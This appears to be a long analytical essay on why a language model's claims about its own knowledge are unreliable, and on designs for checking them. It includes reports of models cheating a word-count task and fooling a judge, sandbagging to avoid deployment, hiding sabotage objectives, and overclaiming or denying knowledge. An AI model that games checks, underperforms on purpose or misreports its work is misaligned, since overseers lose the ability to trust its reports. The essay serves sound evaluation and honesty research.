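The first premise describes a self-assessment evaluation. Mistral-7B's claims about invented Spanish words support the second, and GPT-3.5's changing answers about real ones support the third. The fourth premise needs the most support, because errors could leave a ranking unchanged if they cancelled out or affected every model equally. The word "alone" matters because a tester who grades some of the answers has evidence besides the self-assessment.

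### The reported share

Let $p$ be the share of terms that a model really knows. Let $s$ be the share of those known terms that it claims to know, and let $f$ be its false-claim rate, the share of unknown terms that it claims to know. True claims then make up $sp$ of all the terms and false claims make up $f(1-p)$, so the share the model reports knowing is

$$R = sp + f(1-p).$$

Suppose two models each claim 95% of the terms they know, but differ in how often they claim terms they don't know.

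| Out of 100 terms | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Terms the model knows | 40 | 50 |
| False-claim rate | 33% | 7% |
| True claims | 38 | 47.5 |
| False claims | 19.8 | 3.5 |
| Reported total | about 58 | 51 |

Model B knows ten more terms, but Model A reports knowing seven more. These figures are illustrative, but the false-claim rates are realistic. In *PhantomBench*, Gemma 3 12B answered yes for 33% of a sample of invented terms when asked whether they exist, and the older Gemma 2 9B did so for 7%. Model A would report knowing more terms than Model B if Model A's false-claim rate were anywhere above about 22%.

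The formula is easier to interpret as $R = f + (s-f)p$. A model that knows nothing scores $f$, and each extra point of real knowledge raises the score by $s-f$ points. The increase is 0.62 points for Model A, 0.88 for Model B, and zero for a model that answers yes to everything, as Mistral-7B did on the Spanish list.

False claims raise a score and false denials lower it. These effects balance when $p = f/(f+1-s)$, which is 87% for Model A and 58% for Model B. The score is too high if a model knows less than this and too low if it knows more. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for language models that grade other models' answers, where passing a wrong answer raises the score just as a false claim does.

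A total can therefore be nearly right while many of the individual claims are wrong. Model B makes 3.5 false claims and 2.5 false denials on average, but its score is only one point too high. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model checked whether recommended items were in a catalog. It made eight errors in one direction and 16 in the other, but these changed the overall rate by only four percentage points.

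A tester who has only the model's yes answers can measure $R$ but not $p$, $s$ or $f$. Even if she assumes that $s$ is 95%, a reported share of 58% would fit a model that knows 61% of the terms and never makes a false claim. It would also fit a model that knows 18% of the terms and falsely claims to know half of the rest. Asking about more terms would give her a more precise measurement of $R$, but it wouldn't show which of these models she has.

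### Solving for the true share

If the tester can measure $s$ and $f$ separately, she can turn the formula around:

$$p = \frac{R-f}{s-f}.$$

For Model A this gives (0.578 − 0.33)/(0.95 − 0.33) = 0.40, and for Model B (0.51 − 0.07)/(0.95 − 0.07) = 0.50, which restores the right order. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where some healthy people test positive and some sick people test negative. It works only if the model claims known terms more often than unknown ones ($s > f$).

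The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by $s-f$. Suppose the tester asks about $N$ terms, estimates $f$ from $m_0$ terms the model doesn't know, and estimates $s$ from $m_1$ terms it does know. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected share, in the notation used here, is

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\dfrac{R(1-R)}{N} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-f)^2}.$$

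With 100 terms, and 50 terms of each kind to estimate $s$ and $f$, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points for Model A and 12 for Model B. The correction gives the right order on average, but the margin for the difference between the models is about 24 points, so the tester couldn't tell which model knew more. With ten times as many terms in each set, that margin falls to about 8 points, just small enough to detect a true gap of 10 points.

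The correction can produce impossible rates when the labeled sample is very small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied it to film recommendations, but had only three labeled examples of films outside the catalog. Three of the four corrected rates fell below zero, which happens whenever the estimate of $f$ is higher than $R$.

Measuring $s$ and $f$ once and applying them to every model can leave the ranking wrong. If the tester used an average false-claim rate of 20% for both models in the example, she would estimate that Model A knows 50% of the terms and Model B knows 41%. Model A would still wrongly rank first, and its lead would grow from about 7 points to 9.

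Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem when using other language models to grade Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the grader, the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and applying the same correction to both models put it 33 points behind. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so one correction could not work for both. Correcting each model separately removed the confidently wrong result, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points.

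The same arithmetic applies to self-assessment. A single grader judged both models in Fiedler's study, but in a self-assessment each model makes its own claims, so there is more reason to expect $s$ and $f$ to vary.

The false-claim rate also has to come from the same kind of question as the score it corrects. When *PhantomBench* asked what invented terms meant instead of whether they existed, Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from 33% to 87%. A rate measured on invented terms may also not apply to real terms the model doesn't know. If Model A accepted 20% of invented terms but 33% of the real terms it doesn't know, a correction based on invented terms would estimate that it knows 50% of the list when it actually knows 40%.

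### Averaging repeated answers

Inconsistency adds random error, which repetition can reduce. If a tester averages $n$ independent runs, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the average is

$$(R-p)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The first term is the square of the bias, the gap between the model's average report and its actual knowledge. It doesn't contain $n$, so repetition doesn't change it.

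Suppose that Model A's answers are random on each run, with a 95% chance of claiming each term it knows and a 33% chance of claiming each term it doesn't. The number of terms it claims then has a standard deviation of about 3.9 from run to run.

| Runs averaged | Random error (standard deviation) | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 17.8 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |

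Averaging 25 runs instead of using one reduces the typical error by less than half a term. The average also looks much more trustworthy than it is, because a conventional 95% interval would extend only about 1.5 terms either side of 57.8, far from the true value of 40.

Repeating a question in one wording doesn't average out the effect of that wording. Suppose that changing the wording moves a model's score with a standard deviation of 10 points, and resampling moves it with a standard deviation of 4. Ten runs of one wording leave a random error of about 10 points, while one run of each of ten wordings leaves about 3.4, so varying the wording is a better use of the same ten runs. But if every wording encourages the model to say yes, the average will still be too high.

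### The reliability cap

Unstable answers also limit how closely a model's claims can track its real knowledge. Suppose a tester asks a model to rate its knowledge of 20 subjects and compares the ratings with its graded results. Classical test theory, the standard theory of psychological measurement, treats each observed score as a true score plus random error. A measure's reliability is the share of variation in its observed scores that comes from true scores.

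If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the correlation the tester sees is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}},$$

where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the ratings and the graded test. Since $r_{\text{true}}$ cannot exceed 1, reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 allow a correlation of at most $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8}$, or about 0.63. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge would get no higher on average.

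The tester can raise this cap by asking more than once. If she averages $k$ sets of ratings, their reliability rises from $r$ to $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. Four sets raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the cap from 0.63 to 0.80. With unlimited repetition the cap approaches 0.89, and noise in the graded test keeps it from going higher.

A low correlation is therefore weaker evidence against self-knowledge when the ratings are noisy. If noise caps the correlation at 0.63 and the tester finds 0.30, the best estimate of the underlying correlation is 0.47. But removing the noise does not guarantee a high correlation. Blandfort and Pawar found that consistent self-predictions had almost no relationship to behavior.

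### Models' accounts of their own unsupported statements

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) compared 12 models' reports of their own errors with an outside judge's assessment. Its benchmark, MirageBench, is about assistants that remember facts about their users. The model receives three facts about each of 150 fictional users. One user, for example, is a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing and whose cat knocked over a coffee.

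The model then does six tasks, such as writing the user's dating profile, choosing a birthday gift and describing the user's home. Sun and colleagues count a claim about the user as over-inference if it relies on a stereotype or has no basis in the facts. The claim that the engineer's apartment has a modern and functional design relies on a stereotype, and the claim that the engineer wants to meet someone with a passion for adventure is a fabrication.

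In a separate step, each model listed the claims in its own response and labeled them as grounded, reasonable, stereotyped or fabricated. The judge was Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12 models, and it listed and labeled 143,616 claims in the same way. A person labeled 400 of these claims without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

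The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Over-inference it reported | Over-inference the judge found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Models that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it, with a rank correlation of −0.60 across all 12 models. Choosing the model that reported the least would have meant choosing Qwen3-8B, which the judge rated the worst of the 12.

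The correlation is uncertain. Sun and colleagues call it exploratory, and its 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. It also depends heavily on two small or old models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Without them, the published rates give a correlation of −0.33.

The range of the self-reports is stronger evidence for the fourth premise. The judge's rates ran from 35% to 49%, a range of 14 points, while the models' self-reported rates ran from 13% to 58%, a range of 45. The reported-share formula applies here, with $p$ as the true rate of over-inference, $s$ as the share of it that a model flags, and $f$ as the share of acceptable claims that it wrongly flags. If every model had the same $s$ and $f$, the self-reports could not vary more than the true rates. They varied about three times as much as the judge's rates, which suggests that they mostly reflect how strictly each model labels claims.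 Sun and colleagues offer the same explanation.

Part of the difference could come from how the models and the judge divided the text into claims. GPT-5.5 found an average of 34 claims in each of its own responses, while the judge found 12. The team has not yet repeated the analysis with a second judge. The judge's rates are probably too high in absolute terms, because a dating profile has to mention what the user is looking for, and the judge counts this as over-inference if the three facts don't support it.

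Self-reports were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. Sun and colleagues tested whether the rates each model reported could identify the responses in which the judge found more over-inference than that model's median. The AUROC ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus, and eight of the 12 models scored at least 0.75. A strict model is strict about all of its responses, so its strictness does not affect how it ranks them.

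The team also asked the models directly what they could infer from the three facts. The judge marked only 0.7% to 4.6% of these inferences as incorrect, but the same models over-inferred in about 42% of their claims when doing the tasks. A tester who relied on the direct question would have missed almost all of this over-inference.

### Newer models hallucinate less

One objection to the second premise is that false claims are becoming rare. For example, Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon on AA-Omniscience. This rate is the closest published equivalent of $f$, although it is based on answers to questions rather than claims to know something.

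For a ranking, however, the differences between models matter more than the average. Claude Fable 5.1's rate on the same benchmark is about 70%. In the first results from Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both had 39% accuracy, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. If those were their false-claim rates, and both models claimed to know 95% of what they did know, GPT-5 would claim to know 86% of the material and Grok 4 would claim to know 76%.

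The objection is stronger when the models know almost everything on the list. With $p$ at 95%, raising the false-claim rate from 5% to 50% adds only about two points to the reported share, because few terms are unknown. But at the 50% rate, a tester who uses the list to find the remaining gaps would miss half of them.

Models can also reduce false claims by denying knowledge they have. A model that knows 80% of the terms, but claims only half of those and none of the others, would report 40%. Large errors in this direction occur, as in GPT-5's denials about economic figures.

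### Steady answers

The third premise fails for models that give the same answer nearly every time, and a critic could point out that many models now do. This does not affect the argument about false claims, because the reported-share formula does not depend on answers varying.

Consistent claims are still some evidence of knowledge, so a tester could count a term only if the model claims it in most runs. How much this reduces false claims depends on how many of them are consistent. If Model A has an independent 33% chance of claiming each unknown term in each run, a majority vote over five runs cuts its false-claim rate to about 20%, and one over 15 runs cuts it to about 8%. But if it always claims the same third of the unknown terms, the rate stays at 33% however many times the tester asks.

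Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat their wrong answers to factual questions. For each wrong answer a model gave at temperature zero, they drew 15 more answers to the same question at temperature 0.5. If all 16 had the same meaning, they called the error self-consistent. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Asking the same question repeatedly therefore exposes a smaller share of larger models' errors.

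Methods based on disagreement between answers failed on the self-consistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors varied and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when they did not. The AUROC for P(True), the model's own estimate that its answer was right, fell from 0.76 to 0.63.

The models were from 2024 and the questions were about facts, so nobody knows how many false answers to "Do you know this term?" are equally consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig also found no sign that more consistent models are more accurate, since the more consistent models in their study repeated more medical mistakes.

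Self-consistent errors differ between models too. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Comparing two models' scores would therefore not cancel most of these errors.

### A bias that every model shares

The best defense of self-assessment is that a tester who only wants to rank models may not need accurate scores. If every model has the same $s$ and $f$, then $R = f + (s-f)p$ rises with $p$, so the model that knows the most gets the highest score. At Model A's rates, a 10-point gap in $p$ shrinks to about 6 points in $R$, but the order of the models is still correct.

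The evidence suggests that bias differs between models. MirageBench found large differences in how strictly models label their own claims. The false-claim rates used in the example of Models A and B came from two generations of one model family, so even comparing a model with its predecessor may be misleading.

Still, if the gap in knowledge is large enough, the more knowledgeable model will score higher even when the models' biases are quite different. If one model knows 30% of the terms and another knows 70%, and the second has a false-claim rate of 7%, the first would need a rate above 57% to overtake it. When the models knew 40% and 50%, a rate of 22% was enough. Leading models often have similar scores, so testers are most likely to face the comparisons that are easiest to reverse.

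### People overclaim too

Psychologists and employers often measure people's knowledge by asking them what they know, so rejecting the first premise's use of this method might seem to rule it out for people too. People do make false claims about their knowledge. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* reports that 64% of 168 participants claimed some knowledge of at least one mathematical concept that does not exist. Most of these claims were mild, and only 7% of the participants rated their knowledge of a nonexistent concept at the midpoint of the scale or higher.

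Researchers who study overclaiming don't take such ratings at face value. *Bible Overclaiming and Intimate Partner Violence* describes a questionnaire with 36 characters and events, some real, such as Cain and Abel, and some invented, such as "The Journey of Aruk". It scores people on how well they distinguish the two, using a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

Here $H$ and $F$ are the shares of real and invented items that a person claims to recognize, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If Models A and B accepted invented terms at the same rates as unknown real ones, A would score 0.64 and B would score 1.50, which ranks the more knowledgeable model first. The comparison with people supports the argument because researchers found that human claims needed controls too.

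When a researcher compares the average answers of two groups of 500 people, individual differences in boastfulness mostly average out within each group. But a comparison of two models has only one respondent on each side, however many times the questions are repeated, so a difference in the models' tendency to overclaim directly affects the result.

### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

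The argument is strongest against using claims alone to report an absolute figure, such as "the model knows 58% of these terms". Models that know very different amounts can produce the same figure, and neither a longer list nor more repetition fixes this. The argument is nearly as strong against ranking models of similar ability, because a moderate difference in their false-claim rates can reverse the order.

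A single wrong answer can cause serious problems even when the total number of facts reported as known is accurate, because false claims and false denials can cancel out. For example, if an analyst removes from a backtest only the facts a model reports knowing, each false denial leaves in a fact that should have been removed.

The argument is weaker against using claims to rank one model's own answers. A constant tendency to overclaim does not affect the ranking, and MirageBench and the studies of stated confidence both found that models often do better than chance. A tester who can check only 20 of 100 answers would usually do better to check the 20 the model is least sure of than to choose at random. Claims can also reveal a very large gap between models, or help a tester decide which subjects to grade first.

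The argument doesn't apply when a study is about the claims themselves. A company may want to know how often its chatbot tells customers it can do something it can't, because customers will act on what they read. The company would still need to find out what the chatbot can do, but it would measure the false claims instead of trying to correct for them.

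## Designs that check a model's claims

A tester can't tell from a model's yes answers alone how many are false, but she can estimate the number by checking a sample. She picks terms at random from those the model claims to know, asks it to define each one in a new conversation, and grades the definitions. Martínez and colleagues did something similar with 100 Spanish words and found that the yes/no count was slightly too high.

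### Grading a sample

Testing only the claimed terms exposes false claims but misses false denials, so the tester should also sample the terms the model said it didn't know. Let $R$ be the share of terms the model claims, $v$ the share of tested claims that hold up, and $w$ the share of tested denials that turn out to be false. The estimated share of terms the model knows is then

$$\hat p = Rv + (1-R)w.$$

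In the earlier example, Model A claims 58% of the terms. About 66% of those claims are true and about 5% of its denials are false, so the estimate is 0.58 × 0.66 + 0.42 × 0.05, or about 40%, which matches the true share. Unlike the correction formula, this calculation doesn't divide by a small number, so it doesn't magnify random error.

Using the model's claims also reduces the number of terms the tester has to grade. Suppose the list has thousands of terms, and she grades 30 claimed terms and 20 denied ones. Her margin of error is about 11 percentage points for Model A and 7 for Model B. If she ignored the claims and graded terms at random, she would need about 80 terms for Model A and 220 for Model B to get the same margins. The reduction is larger for Model B because its claims separate known from unknown terms better.

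Testing a sample of the model's claims is the most direct remedy for false claims, but it requires an answer key for the sample. It corrects only the total, so the tester still doesn't know which of the untested claims are false. If she uses multiple-choice questions instead of asking for definitions, lucky guesses will make some false claims look true.

### Adding invented terms

A test that uses invented terms needs no answer key, because any claim to know one is false. If a model claims to know 10 of 50 invented terms, its false-claim rate on such terms is about 20%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 33%.

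The tester has to measure this rate for every version of a model. In *PhantomBench*, a version of Mistral 7B specialized in law gave information about invented legal terms 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the original. Specializing a small Gemma model in medicine cut its rate on invented medical terms from 90% to 47%.

The main doubt, raised by Fan and colleagues' results, is whether models reject invented terms more readily than real ones they don't know. *PhantomBench* offers some evidence against this. When models abstained, they mostly did so in similar ways for invented and rare concepts, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typo. With common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed and declined only the specific question, such as where it was discovered.

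The results may also depend on how convincing the invented items are. Two people rated the benchmark's invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones. They rated its invented names of events, works and places equally plausible but less specific. A model might reject these names because they are vague, and the test would then understate how often the model makes false claims about real names.

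A tester can check whether the model rejects her invented terms more easily than real terms it doesn't know. She grades the model's definitions of a sample of real terms and, among those it failed to define, estimates the share it had claimed to know. If the model claimed a third of those but only a fifth of the invented terms, the invented terms are too easy to reject, and she should use the rate from the real ones.

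She should also turn off web search, because a rate measured with it on would partly reflect the search engine. *PhantomBench* reports that search often helps chatbots abstain on invented concepts, probably because it finds no matches. Its check for existing terms used text that ends in 2023, so a term coined since then could pass as invented.

### Repeating and rewording

A tester can deal with unstable answers by asking each question in several wordings instead of repeating one, and by publishing the range of scores as well as the average.

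The context of a question can affect a model's answer as much as the wording does. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), models answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions, then were asked the same questions again in a game. On the questions they chose to answer in the game, their answers differed from the originals nearly 30% of the time, although the game gave them no reason to change. Weaker models changed their answers more often. A published range should therefore cover different settings, such as a question asked alone and one asked within a longer task.

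The range of scores shows how much a result depends on the tester's choices, but it can't reveal a false claim that the model makes however the question is worded.

### Asking about AI systems in general

Blandfort and Pawar found that models' answers about AI agents in general predicted the models' behavior about as well as their answers about themselves did. This comparison is easy to add to other evaluations. The tester asks each question twice, once about the model and once about capable language models in general. If the answers about the model itself are no more accurate, the tester has no reason to treat them as information about that model.

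She can make this comparison with the terms she has graded. Only the terms on which the two answers differ can show which is better, because exactly one answer then matches the graded result. If they differ on 12 terms and the answer about the model itself is right on ten, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. A split of six and six would suggest that the model's answers about itself reflect only how well known each term is.

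When testers can't measure a behavior directly, they can also ask a model what AI agents in general would do, rather than what it would do itself. When models were given only a description of a situation, their answers about AI agents in general predicted their own behavior with a correlation of +0.16, compared with +0.04 for their answers about themselves. The advantage was clear on PropensityBench, where models denied that they or any other named model would use a forbidden tool, but gave more varied answers about AI agents in general.

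The average measured behavior of other models predicted the target model's behavior even better, at +0.53 across the nine evaluations. Once Blandfort and Pawar accounted for this average, self-reports based on a description added no detectable information, and self-reports based on the exact test items added only a little. None of these substitutes can show where a model differs from other models, so they are least useful for a new model with unusual abilities.

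### Stating the cost of a wrong answer

Testers who penalize wrong answers usually apply the penalty only when they calculate the score, so the prompt gives the model no reason to be cautious. Kalai and colleagues propose open-rubric scoring, in which each question includes the scoring rules for wrong answers and abstentions.

The tester can state the rule as a penalty or as a reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point. Deducting $L$ points for a wrong answer and giving nothing for an abstention creates the same incentive as giving nothing for a wrong answer and

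$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

points for an abstention. As before, $t$ is also the threshold above which guessing pays, such as 75% for a penalty of 3. The right penalty depends on the use. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator.

Researchers tested a consistency check on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the program kept the first answer, and otherwise it recorded an abstention. The researchers compared scores with and without the check, first with no scoring rule in the prompt and then with a stated rule equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9.

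Each cell gives the score without the check, then the score with it. At a penalty of 0, the score equals accuracy.

| Model | Rule not stated, penalty 0 | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
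| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no rule stated, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

The improvement at a penalty of 0 comes simply from picking the better of the two answers. The researchers changed the check to do this because abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalized. At a penalty of 1, the check helped even when the prompt didn't mention the rule, so penalizing errors is enough to make the check worthwhile.

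Stating the rule also lets models adjust to it. Without the check, GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt included the rule. Kalai and colleagues report that models abstained more as the stated threshold rose in all cases but one.

The models didn't adjust enough and still answered too often. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models had been told these thresholds.

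Open rubrics also make it easier to tell whether a model declines to answer out of caution or ignorance. In the earlier comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions and was less accurate than o4-mini. When the prompt said that wrong answers would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. It had therefore been declining some questions it could answer correctly, although most of the extra guesses were wrong.

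A tester could use the same rule for claims of knowledge by warning the model that she will ask for some definitions and deduct points for wrong ones. This addresses the incentive to say yes, but it works only as well as the model can judge its chances of answering correctly. Kalai and colleagues tested answers to factual questions, so the effect on claims such as "I know this term" is unknown. They also note that real users rarely state a threshold, so a score under an open rubric may not reflect how a model behaves in ordinary use.

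### Choices instead of claims

Psychologists can't ask a monkey or a rat how sure it is, so they let the animal skip trials and see whether it skips the ones it would get wrong. Ackerman adapted this method for language models, so that researchers can test a model's knowledge of its limits through its choices instead of its descriptions.

In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a fictional teammate, and the goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. Ackerman explains that the model first sees the teammate's results on 50 earlier questions, so it can judge how good the teammate is. Suppose the model would get half the questions right and the teammate 60%. If the model delegated everything, the team would score 60%. If it kept exactly the questions it could answer and the teammate got 60% of the rest right, the team would score 80%. A model that claims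 to know everything would keep every question and score 50%.

Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions about science and general facts. He calculated how closely each model's decisions to answer matched its earlier results. Since a model could do well by recognizing questions that are hard for everyone, he used partial correlations, which remove the part of the relationship that other variables can explain. These variables included the subject, the length of the question and, for some models, the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

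Many of the 17 models did better than chance, and newer ones generally did better than older ones. But the highest partial correlation was only 0.3, and few models succeeded on all four sets of questions. Some had the information but used it poorly. For models whose probabilities are available, Ackerman also correlated the decisions with how evenly each model had originally spread its probability over the answer options. The correlation was nearly 0.5 for the best model, which suggests that an internal signal of uncertainty influenced its choices.

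Habits from chat training could hide such a signal. Some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who had got every question right, and OpenAI's models almost always leaned toward answering. Other models relied on misleading cues, and several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above what the better partner would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

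A second game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. It sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer, and is told that the answer was wrong and that it should choose another. A model that can work out what it would say should avoid that option. Some answers change anyway, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the prompt said only that the previous response had been lost. If $c_w$ and $c_n$ are the shares of answers that change in the "wrong" and "lost" versions, the score is

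$$\frac{c_w - c_n}{1 - c_n}.$$

For example, a model that changes 30% of its answers in the "lost" version and 65% in the "wrong" version scores 0.5, and a model with perfect anticipation would score 1. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Models could also raise their score by guessing at random, picking implausible options or answering more erratically. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain.

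The games reduce the risk that a model copies its answers from human text, because people have written little about when a language model should delegate a question. They don't remove the risk of trained answers, since developers may have taught a model to recognize the kinds of questions it is bad at. The games measure how well a model separates what it knows from what it doesn't, so they can't replace a count of known terms. The newest model Ackerman tested dates from August 2025, and current models may do better.

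### Reading reliability from internal states

A tester with access to a model's activations does not need to rely on its claims. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) built a detector that uses a model's internal states to predict whether an answer is reliable.

One method starts with the scores the model gives to possible tokens at each step of its answer. It uses these scores to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, which arises when several continuations are reasonable, and epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the model lacks knowledge. It then uses the estimates to find the most informative tokens, combines the model's activations at those tokens into one compact summary, and feeds it to a small classifier called a probe.

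Zhou and colleagues also varied the information in the prompt. Correct information made the models more accurate and more confident, but misleading information often made them confidently wrong. A tester who relied on the model's probabilities alone would trust many of those answers. The probe was better than the probabilities at detecting unreliable answers in several open models.

This fits the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that a model's activations can contain a warning that has too little effect on its reply. A probe can help with false claims like these, but not when the activations contain no warning. It also needs graded answers for training and access to the model's internals, which testers of commercial models usually lack. The tester should check the probe on graded examples from her own subject before relying on it, since Kadavath and colleagues' trained estimate of knowledge,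 P(IK), did much worse on new kinds of tasks.

### Training models to confess

Developers can also try to make the reports themselves more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a user, the model receives a request for a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

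A separate model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after the sentences without getting the counts right, then admitted in its confession that it had not complied.

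In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. The model would have hidden about 9% of its misbehavior if it misbehaved half the time, and 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time.

The judge that rewards confessions has no answer key, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake solution. Cheating then earns more reward on the main task, on average. But if a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, the model earns more by confessing honestly whenever the judge accepts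 honest confessions more than half the time. The judge should usually do so, because a specific trick is easy to admit and the admission is easy to check.

One experiment supports this. OpenAI trained a model on the word-count task with a judge that was poor at counting. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training it confessed nearly every time it had failed.

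The argument is weaker when a model reports that nothing went wrong, because the judge would have to check the whole answer to verify the report, which may be as hard as doing the task. False claims of knowledge often come with such a report, since a model that mistakes a familiar-looking term for one it knows has not detected an error to report. Barak and colleagues report that models failed to confess more often because of confusion than because of intentional misbehavior. They add that a model may confess honestly when asked about something but not mention problems nobody asked about.

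A comparison of confessions before and after training found that the trained model was much more likely to admit bad behavior when it had occurred. Training made little difference when there was nothing to confess. Results seemed to get worse on one test, where the model had a reason to answer badly on purpose because a high score would prevent its deployment. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a high score.

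Honesty learned on one kind of task can carry over to another. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then confess them. When later questioned about sabotage tasks, these models were more likely to reveal hidden objectives, even when the prompt pressured them to conceal those objectives. This suggests that such training might reduce false denials, where a model has the information but doesn't report it. It is less relevant to false claims that come from a mistaken sense of knowing.

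### When training changes the behavior

Training a model to describe its own behavior can also change that behavior. Blandfort and Pawar trained models to report their own leaning toward "yes". For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between reports and behavior rose from 0.46 to 0.93, but the leaning itself shifted by about 27 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a Gemma model. They call this a fixed-point problem because a developer can retrain the model on its new behavior, but this may change the behavior again.

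A model's self-reports can also match its behavior better because the behavior has become more like that of other models. On the test of demographic bias, training raised the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior by 0.22. But the average behavior of other models, which uses no information from Llama, also predicted Llama's behavior better after training, by 0.13. Only the remaining 0.09 is evidence of better self-knowledge.

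The skill was also narrow. In another experiment, Llama learned to predict features of its own next answer, and its accuracy on new types of question rose from 46% to 74%. But its descriptions of how it behaves across many situations hardly improved, with the average correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19.

Evaluators testing a model's knowledge need to grade it again after any training meant to improve its claims. A model trained to admit ignorance may simply deny more of what it knows, as some models did after unlearning.

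### The test of 100 terms, redesigned

The tester can combine several of these remedies without much extra work:

1. Mix the 100 real terms with 50 invented ones, and turn off web search.
2. Ask about each term in a separate conversation, in five different wordings. State that a correct definition earns one point, a wrong one costs three, and "no" earns nothing, so the model should say yes only if it is more than 75% sure.
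3. Count a term as claimed if the model says yes in at least three of the five wordings. Record the total for each wording as well.
4. Pick 30 claimed and 20 denied real terms at random. In new conversations, ask for definitions and have a person grade them against a key.
5. Ask the same five questions about capable language models in general, and compare the two sets of answers on the graded terms.

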